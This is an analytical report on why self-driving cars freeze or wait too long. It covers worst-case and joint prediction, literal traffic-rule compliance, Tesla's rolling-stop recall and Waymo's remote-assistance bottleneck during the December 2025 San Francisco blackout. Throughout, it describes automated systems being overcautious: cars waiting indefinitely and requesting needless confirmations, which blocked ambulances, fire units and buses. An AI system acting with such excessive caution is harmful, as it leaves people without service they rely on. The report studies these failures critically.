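Part of the difficulty is that uncertainty about where other cars will be grows quickly with time. Suppose a planner knows a car's exact position and speed, but allows for the driver to accelerate or brake at up to 3 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds the car could be up to ½·3·*t*² metres ahead of or behind its expected position. That is 1.5 metres after one second, 6 metres after two and 24 metres after four. A planner looking four seconds ahead must treat a stretch of nearly 50 metres as possibly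 occupied by this one car. In a lane where cars travel at 15 metres per second, two seconds apart, the stretches for neighbouring cars begin to overlap after about three seconds, and from then on the planner treats the whole line of traffic as having no gaps.

In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of assumption slows a car in simulations that drew on recorded highway traffic. A worst-case planner that allowed for accelerations of 3 metres per second squared and looked four seconds ahead had no collisions and averaged 15.75 metres per second. A planner that used a single prediction for each driver averaged 19.86 metres per second and collided in 27% of runs. Their own planner starts with a narrow range of speed changes for every driver, widens it for any driver who goes outside it, and always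 keeps a fallback path ready. It averaged 19.31 metres per second without a collision.

In these runs, the worst-case planner's extra caution slowed it by almost a fifth and prevented no additional crashes. It did keep more space, coming no closer than 6.5 metres to another vehicle, compared with 1.5 metres for the adaptive planner. The test looks small, since three collisions in eleven runs would give the 27% collision rate. The adaptive planner also starts by expecting other drivers to behave well, which leaves it more exposed to a driver whose first surprising move is violent.

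Narrower predictions help, but Trautman argues that they cannot solve the problem. Even if a robot knew exactly where every person would walk, its planner would still have to find a route through the space those paths leave. As more people crowd into the same space, the best remaining route becomes longer or riskier, until there is no good route. Uncertainty about where people will walk can only make this worse.

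He gives the example of people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. They would make room, but the robot predicts that the row will stay unbroken, so it goes all the way round them. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot drove into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Traffic works the same way. A car with flawless sensors and a perfect forecast would still be stuck if the lane it was trying to enter was too dense to offer an acceptable gap. The prediction that nobody will slow down is also self-confirming, because other drivers have no reason to slow down while the car waits.

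Better sensors alone do not prevent freezing, because they show the car more precisely where everyone is now but not what everyone would do if the car began to move. Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty in the predictions contributes to freezing. Trautman concludes that it contributes little, while *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists it as one cause but agrees that even perfect predictions of each individual would not be enough to prevent freezing. Growing uncertainty probably contributes more in cars, because they have to look further ahead than a robot at walking pace.

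### Predicting everyone together

People get through crowds because they adjust to one another. Trautman's solution is to predict the robot and the people together, so that each person's likely path depends on the robot's. His method starts with a separate prediction for everyone, including the robot, and multiplies them:

probability of a set of paths ∝ *ψ* × (robot's path) × (person 1's path) × (person 2's path) × …

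Without *ψ*, this would be ordinary independent prediction. The factor *ψ* lowers the probability of any set of paths in which two of the walkers come too close. For each pair, at each moment, it contains the term

1 − *α*·e^(−*s*²/(2*h*²))

where *s* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room people like to keep and *α* is slightly less than 1. If *α* is 0.99, two paths that meet at the same point have their probability multiplied by 0.01. At a distance of *h* the multiplier is 0.4, and at three times *h* it is almost 1, so people who are far apart hardly affect each other.

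In the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder, it is now very improbable that the robot goes straight through while they walk on unchanged, because they would collide. The robot could instead go through while each person shifts a little to the side, which remains fairly likely because it differs only slightly from what they would have done anyway. The planner can therefore choose a path that did not exist under independent prediction.

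Trautman warns against assuming that everyone will give way to the robot. That would open plenty of paths, but it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Under joint prediction, the robot expects some cooperation and keeps checking whether it gets any. If a person walks straight on, the prediction changes and the robot goes around them.

He tested the idea in 488 runs through a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the best joint planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's movement independently, and so did not account for cooperation, behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its abrupt detours made it less safe as well as less efficient. The result carries over to cars only in part, because wrongly predicting that someone will cooperate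 is far more dangerous at 30 mph than at walking pace.

For cars, the evidence comes mainly from simulation. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, had several planners merge from a ramp into the path of one other vehicle, 600 times each. In half of the runs the other driver tended to yield, and in the other half to speed up. The planners differed in what they assumed about that driver:

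| What the planner assumed | Merged in front | Average time taken | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst case | 1.0% | 5.9 s | 4.1 m |
| The driver would not react | 4.6% | 5.2 s | 2.0 m |
| The driver would react, by yielding or speeding up | 24.6% | 4.9 s | 2.7 m |

None of the planners had a collision. The worst-case planner almost never merged in front, even though half of the drivers were inclined to let it. Dropping in behind is usually better only when the other driver speeds up. The planner that expected the other driver to react merged in front far more often than the one that did not, and it kept further away from the other car. A more elaborate planner, which nudged forward to test how the other driver would respond, merged in front in 43% of runs.

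At a simulated intersection without signals, the worst-case planner crossed first 2.6% of the time and the reactive one 23.9%. Both sets of figures make the reactive planner look better than it would in real traffic. The simulated drivers followed the same model of behaviour that the planner used to predict them, and real drivers would not follow it as closely. The simulations also had only two vehicles, and a planner that must consider the reactions of ten has far more combinations to work through.

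### Stopping at a green light

Outsiders can seldom tell which part of a self-driving car's software made it stop, but in one recent case they could. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. The car had a green light for a left turn, but it slowed as it reached the intersection, then stopped and blocked the traffic behind it.

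The self-driving car stopped at a green light because another car was approaching from the west. The other car had a red light and was about to stop, but Autoware's prediction software does not take traffic lights into account. It forecast that the other car would continue through the intersection at its current speed, so the planner gave way, which was reasonable given that forecast.

The prediction did not account for the colour of the other driver's light, which any human in the same place would have taken for granted. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation, and the problem arose even without a dense crowd or a long forecast. Better sensors would not have helped, because the researchers had bypassed Autoware's perception software and given it the true position of every vehicle. RSS handles this case easily because it gives priority to the route with the green light and lets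 the car assume that cross traffic will stop if it still has room to.

That assumption can also fail. In another Michigan test, which used a real car on a track with virtual traffic, a vehicle ran a red light. Autoware had the green light and braked, but still hit the vehicle. A good prediction system would rate a driver approaching a red light as very likely to stop, but would also check for signs that this one won't, such as a failure to slow down. Autoware is a research system that crashed far more often than human drivers in these tests, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often commercial robotaxis make the same ones, but the case does show how a planner can freeze while working as designed.

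Some freezes come from the planner's own rules, and more accurate predictions would not prevent them. *SafePlanner* (2026), a study that searched for faults in the planner of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, describes a car that stayed behind a stopped vehicle near an intersection. Apollo forbids all lane changes near intersections, even to get around an obstacle. In another case, the car had stopped at a stop sign with its front just over the line when the software calculated a new route. The change of route switched the car out of the mode that handles stop signs, and it never set off again.

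## Following traffic law to the letter among drivers who do not

Apollo's developers chose its ban on lane changes near intersections, but many of a planner's rules come from traffic law. Human drivers treat some of those laws as approximate, especially at bottlenecks, where strict obedience slows them down. A car that obeys them exactly can lose its turn or get stuck, and the problem is worse if its software is stricter than the law.

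### Where practice differs from the rules

The details vary by state, but these are typical of US roads:

| Place | Written rule | What many drivers do | What a strictly literal car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy four-way stop | Stop fully, then go in order of arrival | Roll forward and go if nobody else claims the turn | Loses its turn |
| Empty four-way stop | Stop fully | Slow to walking pace and carry on | Stops, which may surprise the driver behind |
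| Lane that ends | Yield to the lane that continues | Take turns, one car from each lane | Waits for a gap |
| Unprotected left turn | Yield to oncoming traffic | Edge into the intersection on green and finish the turn as the light changes | May wait at the line for the whole green |
| Blocked lane with a solid centre line | Keep to the right of the line | Cross it when the oncoming lane is clear | Stops behind the obstruction |
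| Freeway ramp | Obey the speed limit | Match the traffic, even above the limit | Joins more slowly than the traffic around it |

Some of these habits are legal. Most states let a driver enter the intersection on green and wait there to turn left, so a car that stays behind the line is stricter than the law requires. Other habits are illegal, such as the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left as soon as the light turns green, before the oncoming cars start moving. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) mentions it as a local driving custom that a self-driving car may have to handle.

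Obeying the speed limit on a freeway probably matters least. If traffic is doing 75 mph and a car joins at 65, the driver 50 metres behind it has about 11 seconds to slow down or change lanes. Failing to merge at all is a bigger problem. *Work in Progress*, an article in The Truth About Cars, describes how Arizona Republic reporters followed Waymo's vans, which then had safety drivers, for 170 miles around Phoenix in 2018. The vans often signalled, gave up and tried again, and one lane change took 83 seconds in moderate traffic. Where a police officer was directing traffic around a crash, dozens of drivers got into the turn lanes well before the van did. The size of the gap that the vans required was probably more important than the by-the-book driving the article blames, since no traffic law makes a lane change take 83 seconds.

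### Waiting for everyone else to stop

Suppose a self-driving car has stopped at a four-way stop, and its software won't let it set off until every other car nearby has stopped too. The driver on the left arrived first and goes. It is the self-driving car's turn next, but a driver on the right is still rolling towards the line, so the car waits. The driver on the right sees it standing still, assumes it is giving way, and goes. By then a driver opposite is rolling forward, so the self-driving car waits again. This can go on as long as other cars keep arriving.

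The software waits for a gap in everyone else's traffic, which gives the car the lowest priority at an intersection where drivers normally take turns. If 900 vehicles an hour arrive at random on the other three roads and the car needs a gap of eight seconds, the gap acceptance formula gives an average wait of about 18 seconds. If those roads have queues, someone is always rolling forward and the car never gets its gap. With turn-taking, the car would go after three others, or in about nine seconds if each takes three seconds.

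In a 2009 test, a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, couldn't get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015, *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, New York Times).

The car waited longer than the law required, though people often tell this story as an example of a car that was too law-abiding. The law required it to stop and respect the order of arrival, but not to wait until everyone else had obeyed the law too.

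The developers solved this by having the car inch forward on its turn while watching for signs that the other drivers were yielding. This breaks no rule if the car has already stopped and is next in line. The movement is also easy to undo, since a car creeping at one metre per second can stop within about 20 centimetres. Brad Templeton, who once worked with Google's team, told The Robot Report that the team programmed special behaviour for four-way stops quite early, because other drivers will take the turn of a car that doesn't assert it. In Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015), Google's Dmitri Dolgov called driving "a social game". None of these accounts includes figures for how much time the inching saved.

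The case is now mainly of historical interest. However, a power cut can recreate the problem at many intersections at once, because drivers in California must treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop.

### Turning a law into software

Before a planner can apply a law, someone has to express it in terms that a computer can check. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study that translated parts of the UK's Highway Code into logic, includes the rule that drivers at a stop sign must stop behind the line and then "wait for a safe gap in the traffic". A computer can easily check the position of the line, but the rule gives no number for a "safe" gap. The programmer has to choose one, and that choice affects how long the car waits.

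*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys methods for making self-driving cars follow traffic law. The simplest is a hard constraint, which makes the planner discard any movement that breaks a traffic rule. One system in the survey looks up local regulations and removes overtaking from the car's options wherever it detects a no-passing zone.

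A planner can instead add a penalty to the score of any movement that breaks a traffic law, and weigh that penalty against delay, discomfort and risk.

Censi and colleagues rank the rules instead, in what they call a rulebook. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that used rulebooks in its cars. The planner compares two movements on the most important rule and consults the next rule only if they tie. Each rule measures how badly a movement violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds spent above the limit. With this rule, a car forced to speed by a more important rule does so as briefly as possible. If the rule recorded only whether the car had broken the limit, the car would have no reason to slow down again.

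### A double-parked van

Suppose a delivery van has double-parked on a street with a solid double yellow line down the middle. The van takes up 2.1 metres of a 3.5-metre lane. A car two metres wide that keeps half a metre from the van has to cross the line by 1.1 metres.

*SafeAuto* (2025), a system that converts written driving rules into logical formulas, includes a rule that drivers must stay to the right of double yellow lines. The exceptions cover some carpool lanes, signs that direct traffic to the other side because the road is closed or blocked, and certain left turns and U-turns. No sign directs traffic around the van, so none of the exceptions applies.

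If the planner treats the ban on crossing a double yellow line as a hard constraint, it discards every path that crosses the line, and a car stuck behind a delivery van waits until the van leaves. According to Fortune (2015), Google's early cars worked this way and never crossed a double yellow line.

When a planner weighs penalties against each other, its choice depends on their sizes. If crossing the line carries a penalty of 60 points and each second of waiting adds one, a planner that looks eight seconds ahead compares 60 points with 8 and waits. Unless it keeps track of the time already lost, it will make the same comparison ten minutes later and wait again. If it does keep track, it crosses after about a minute. Cutting the crossing penalty to 5 points would get the car past the van at once, but the car would also cross the line to pass a bus that would have moved in six seconds.

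Censi and colleagues apply ranked rules to a similar case. Their car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line and leave more room. Getting past the obstacle is the top priority, so stopping is the worst choice. The car squeezes past if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, and crosses the line if the order is reversed.

The van leaves no room to pass within the lane. If the car's rules rank getting past above staying in the lane, it crosses as soon as the oncoming lane is clear. Otherwise it waits behind the van, however long the delay, because a lower-ranked rule only breaks ties between options that satisfy the higher-ranked rules equally well.

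*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks avoiding collisions first, obeying no-overtaking signs second and a rule that mainly affects traffic flow last. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on conflicting traffic rules, ranks road markings sixth of nine, below traffic lights and the directions of people controlling traffic, and does not list keeping traffic moving at all. A car following either ranking would probably stay behind the van.

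Ranking traffic rules by priority can also keep a car from getting stuck in an intersection. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) ranks the rule that gives right of way to a car already inside an intersection above the rule for a red light. A car that has edged out to turn left could therefore finish its turn after the light changes.

Ranked rules also have a weakness when outcomes are uncertain. Crossing the line nearly always carries slightly more risk of a collision than standing still. If avoiding collisions is the top rule and the planner counts every difference in risk, the car will never pass the van. Censi and colleagues avoid this in theory by ranking definite outcomes rather than probabilities. A planner on the road has to treat risks below some threshold as equal, so someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Censi and colleagues suggest that national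 regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities.

### The case for obeying the law exactly

Donald Norman, a design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a 2015 New York Times article that self-driving cars have to learn the right amount of aggression for the local culture. One objection is that traffic law is useful because it creates shared expectations. A pedestrian at a stop sign can step out knowing what drivers are supposed to do. If cars stopped only when their software calculated that it was necessary, the pedestrian would have to guess whether each car would stop.

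Common practice is an unreliable guide to safety. Some drivers who roll through stop signs crash, and most of the others have probably had some luck. A company that programmed its cars to do the same would spread the habit to every car running that software.

Companies can also expect regulators to act on deliberate violations. The police notices that California introduced in July 2026 go to the DMV, which reviews each incident and decides what the manufacturer has to fix, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. A car that rolls through a stop sign is a more obvious candidate for a notice than one that waits there for 30 seconds too long.

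These are good reasons to keep cars from copying whatever people do, but they are weaker when the law serves no purpose. On the street with the van, for example, nobody benefits when cars queue rather than cross an empty lane.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla provided the clearest test of how US regulators treat software that copies human drivers' traffic violations. In October 2020, the company added a "rolling stop" option to Full Self-Driving (Beta), driver-assistance software that a human has to supervise. The option let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph.

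Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

- the option was switched on;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was moving at less than 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had a good enough view;
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

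Otherwise the car came to a full stop.

Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss its rolling-stop feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. Tesla described the recall as voluntary, though the timing suggests that the meetings prompted it.

NHTSA (2022) briefly explained in its recall notice that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash, but did not discuss whether Tesla's seven conditions removed that risk. After 15 months, Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature. This is weak evidence of safety, because the software went to a limited group of early users who were supposed to be watching the road, and nobody published how many rolling stops the cars had made. Even without a known crash, Tesla recalled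 the feature, which deliberately broke traffic law, and called it a safety defect in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*.

The recall is weak evidence about excessive caution because the feature worked only when no other cars were moving nearby, so it would not have helped the Google car in 2009. The feature also saved very little time. At a typical braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, slowing from 5.6 mph to a stop and speeding up again adds about 1.3 seconds, plus any pause at the line. The recall did not affect inching forward after a full stop, which does help at a busy intersection.

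### Insisting on the right of way

Strict rule-following can also make a car not cautious enough. In the University of Michigan tests, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware kept going in roundabouts when it had the right of way, even if drivers entering from side roads failed to yield. It reacted only once they were already in its path, and several of these encounters ended in crashes.

The same software behaved very differently when it was the one that had to yield:

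| Situation in the simulated roundabout | Runs | Ended in a crash | Unusually cautious beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware entering, with a duty to yield | 120 | 7% | 78% |
| Autoware already inside, with the right of way | 222 | 46% | Less than 1% |

The researchers deliberately chose many risky situations, so the crash figures do not represent ordinary driving. Still, Autoware was too cautious when it had to yield and not cautious enough when it had priority. Making it less cautious everywhere would have shortened its waits but probably caused more crashes inside the roundabout.

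Liu and colleagues find it understandable that the car did not yield, but conclude that it should have been more careful with drivers who showed no sign of stopping. RSS likewise forbids a car to insist on its right of way. Arizona Republic reporters saw a better response from a Waymo van, which had a green light but stopped short of the intersection as a Honda skidded through a red one. Waymo would not say whether the software or the safety driver had braked.

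A good driver, human or automated, uses the rules to predict what others will probably do, then checks whether they are doing it. Such a driver goes at a four-way stop when the others leave room, even if they haven't quite stopped, and brakes in a roundabout for someone who should yield but clearly won't.

### What the law allows

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that its cars are designed to obey the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users. Swerving across a solid line to avoid a child would clearly qualify, but crossing it to get past a double-parked van might not, because the main benefit is to traffic flow. The manufacturer could argue that a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but the rule does not settle the point.

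Many US states let any driver cross the centre line to get around an obstruction after yielding to oncoming traffic. A car programmed with the rule against crossing the centre line but not this exception would be stricter than the law, as the Google car was.

Germany has a more explicit procedure for when a self-driving car can continue only by breaking traffic law. Its Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther. Under the government's bill for the act, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the car must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a way to continue and sends data about the scene to a "technical supervisor", who must be human and who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that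 would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it.

The bill's explanatory notes also cover rules that a car cannot follow, for example because they depend on communicating with other road users. The car may still operate, but not in places where it would need to follow those rules. Level crossings without barriers, for example, might be excluded.

California's rule lets the car make an exception by itself, but only for safety. The German procedure can cover a manoeuvre meant only to keep the car moving, but the car has to stop and request approval first. *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024) explains that the supervisor does not have to watch each car all the time, and the bill allows one person to be responsible for several. A German robotaxi behind the van would therefore stop, propose crossing the line and wait for the supervisor's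 approval, holding up the cars behind it.

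## Stopping to ask a remote worker, and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Some American robotaxis are also designed to stop and wait for a human's approval. Waymo's cars sometimes do this at traffic lights that have lost power. The answer usually comes within seconds, and the drivers behind may not notice the pause. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's remote staff received so many requests at once that they fell behind, and stalled cars blocked intersections, buses and an ambulance.

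### What remote workers see and do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how they use remote staff. Most replied that their staff can only advise. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck follows a suggestion only if its software can find a safe way to do so. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, as Markey's office noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the replies.

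Waymo's cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. In its letter to the senator, Waymo said that a car may also send one as an extra check when it could confidently proceed. Some requests have nothing to do with traffic, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.

The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what its software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. They can answer a question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker's guidance let a car on a narrow, blocked street make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which its software normally avoids. In another, the car waited to follow a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

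If the car rejects every suggestion, the remote worker can do little more. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. On a city street, somebody has to go to the car and drive or tow it away.

Remote workers can also give wrong answers. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Asking for help does not always make the car safer, so the benefit has to be weighed against the delay.

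### What happens while the car waits

Remote workers answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter. Very little of that is transmission time. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 0.25 seconds to or from the Philippines, where about half of the remote workers are. Markey's office treats the longer delay as a safety risk. That delay may matter when a scene is changing quickly, but a half-second round trip cannot explain why a car stands still for two minutes.

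Waymo says that when a car requests help from a remote worker, it usually resolves the problem before anyone answers. This lets a small staff support a large fleet. However, Waymo (2026) described a stricter procedure for dark traffic lights in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and wait until a worker has dealt with the request.

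Waymo says its cars ask a remote worker to avoid crossing an intersection when they shouldn't. A car might need this second opinion because a traffic light that looks dark may be working. Suppose that on an ordinary day one light in 1,000 is out, and that the car's cameras miss the lit lamp at one in 1,000 working lights, perhaps because of low sun. A light that looks dark is then about as likely to be working as not. If the car treats a working light as a four-way stop, it could pull out in front of drivers who have a green.

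If a blackout has put out nine lights in ten, however, the same calculation gives a probability of more than 99.9% that a light that looks dark really is dark, so the car has little reason to ask a remote worker. The software can account for this only if it has information about the blackout. A car that judges each light separately will keep asking at one intersection after another.

A car that waits at a dark traffic light is at the front of its lane, so it holds up everyone behind it. If drivers from four directions take turns and each takes three seconds, each lane gets a turn every 12 seconds, and a lane blocked for two minutes loses ten turns. Drivers who swerve around the car also disrupt the order for everyone else.

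When Waymo's cars lose contact with remote staff, they can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora wrote that its trucks would likewise make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if a request went unanswered for any reason. During the blackout, though, Waymo's cars were mostly still in contact but waiting for a slow answer. Waymo's filing describes no time limit after which a car at a dark traffic light stops waiting and looks for a place to pull over.

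### How many people answer

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty in February 2026, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They included a US-based team that handles crashes, police and towing, so they may not all have been free for routine questions. Each request also goes only to a worker certified for that type of question. Waymo has not published how many workers were on duty on the day of the blackout.

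All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said software improvements had materially reduced the number of requests per mile. The state's stoppage reports, which count only requests that come with a stop, showed no such reduction between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Waymo plans its remote staffing using past requests by city and time of day, along with expected trips and mileage. This works when cars run into unrelated problems, because their requests are spread out over time. In a blackout, many cars run into the same problem at once, so their requests arrive together.

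Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars is the most useful of these in a sudden emergency, because it does not require finding trained people at short notice.

### How a queue of requests can stop a fleet

If cars ask remote workers slightly more questions, a fleet that was coping can become mostly stationary. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the blackout area at some point on 20 December.

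Suppose all 829 cars are on the road at once, and each moving car meets a dark traffic light every two minutes. At 20% of these lights, the car stops and asks a remote worker for confirmation. While all the cars are moving, the fleet would send 829 ÷ 2 × 0.2 ≈ 83 requests a minute. If 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, they can handle only 40, so a queue forms.

A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. This happens when 400 cars are still moving, because together they send 40 requests a minute, as many as the remote workers answer. The other 429 are stopped at intersections. Each waits 429 ÷ 40 = 10.7 minutes, then drives off and has a one in five chance of stopping again at the next dark light.

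More generally, if *N* is the number of cars, *T* the minutes between dark lights, *p* the share of lights at which a car asks and *c* the number of requests the staff can clear per minute, then once the staff are overloaded

cars waiting = *N* − *c* × *T* / *p*

Changing only the share of lights at which cars ask gives these results:

| Cars ask at | Requests per minute if all cars are moving | Cars standing | Wait per request |
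|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of dark lights | 21 | About 10 | Half a minute |
| 12% | 50 | 162 | 4 minutes |
| 15% | 62 | 296 | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 83 | 429 | 11 minutes |
| 30% | 124 | 562 | 14 minutes |

At 5%, the ten or so stopped cars are the ones whose requests workers are answering. At 20%, the cars ask four times as often, but about 43 times as many are stopped. The staff keep up, with a negligible queue, until the rate reaches just under 10%. Beyond that, the queue grows quickly, with about 270 cars stopped after ten minutes and more than 400 after half an hour.

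Doubling the staff to 40 would also nearly solve the problem, leaving a few dozen cars stopped at a time. But the extra workers would have little to do on an ordinary day, and an operator would have to get them to their desks within minutes. Having the cars ask fewer unnecessary questions is cheaper, provided they can cross safely without asking.

The example shows how a fleet could cross dark traffic lights for hours with little trouble and then come to a standstill. It does not estimate how long cars waited in San Francisco, because the 829 cars were probably not all on the road at the same time and some would have been stuck behind others.

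### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. This timeline combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

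| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out and then gets stuck behind a stalled Waymo car |
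| 5:32 PM | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where another Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives more reports of trouble with self-driving cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. The car at the substation doesn't disprove this, since it may have stopped for the emergency scene rather than a traffic light. The filing gives no reason for the surge in requests around five. The sun set around then, and Saturday evening traffic may have been building. Either could have made the cars less certain, but the queue example suggests that no dramatic change was needed if the staff were already close to their limit.

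Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because a car without a passenger still has to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or a parking place. That probably helps explain why so many of the city's reports came in after 5:55. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, later said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

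Waymo was slow to disclose the scale of the problem. In its first statement, it acknowledged only that some vehicles "remained stationary longer than usual", as quoted in Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). At a regulators' conference on 9 January, its representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, it filed a timeline and the number of stops, but not the number of stalled cars.

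### 1,593 stops, not 1,593 cars

Between noon and 11 PM, Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppage events of at least two minutes in the affected area. Several accounts misreported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, including a public hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so many of them must have stopped more than once. The average was just under two stops per car, though the number may have varied widely between cars.

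More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED about 62 retrievals by the company's roadside staff or tow trucks, plus two cases in which first responders moved a car. The city has records of first responders moving a car in at least four cases. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so the total doesn't show how many were blocking a lane.

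A stop that ended by itself was not necessarily brief. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together they add up to at least 53 hours of standing cars. They happened within 11 hours on 20 December, in part of one city. By comparison, the stoppage reports for the third quarter of 2026 show about 1,760 stops with remote help per day across all of California, including stops as short as 30 seconds.

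Waymo argues that the total overstates its effect on traffic because not all of the stops happened at dark lights. Some cars may have been stuck at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The company adds that an expert would have to review each case to be sure the stopped car needed the help it received. Both points are fair, though the state's definition should already exclude cars that were only yielding. Figures for the same streets on an ordinary Saturday would show roughly how many of the stops the blackout caused, but Waymo's filing does not include them.

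Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. KQED reported that they did so "without incident", but the post claims only that they crossed successfully, which would include a car that waited ten minutes first. Even if each of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that needed help came before a separate crossing, at least three-quarters of the crossings involved no such stop. The cars could usually handle a dark signal, but long waits at a minority of signals were enough to cause the jams.

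### Delays to ambulances, fire engines and buses

The city's records show far fewer incidents but describe the harm better. Staff identified 42 separate reports involving self-driving cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 reports mentioned more than one car. One Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

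The most serious case involved an ambulance sent out at 5:14 PM. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 to find out when help would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city does not say whether the delay harmed the patient.

At the fire near Grant Avenue, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car completely blocked another unit's route. At 5:32, the city had sent Waymo an electronic message to avoid the area, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company. At the substation, firefighters had to move the car themselves before more units could get in.

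In seven of the reports, stalled Waymo cars blocked the city's Muni buses and trains, delaying one by 41 minutes. Transit controllers heard about more cases, but staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. The city therefore believes the count of 42 is a considerable undercount.

Waymo's phone line also became a bottleneck. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 PM and 8 PM and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so the waits tied up staff when the service was overstretched. Since July 2026, state law has required calls to such lines to be answered within 30 seconds.

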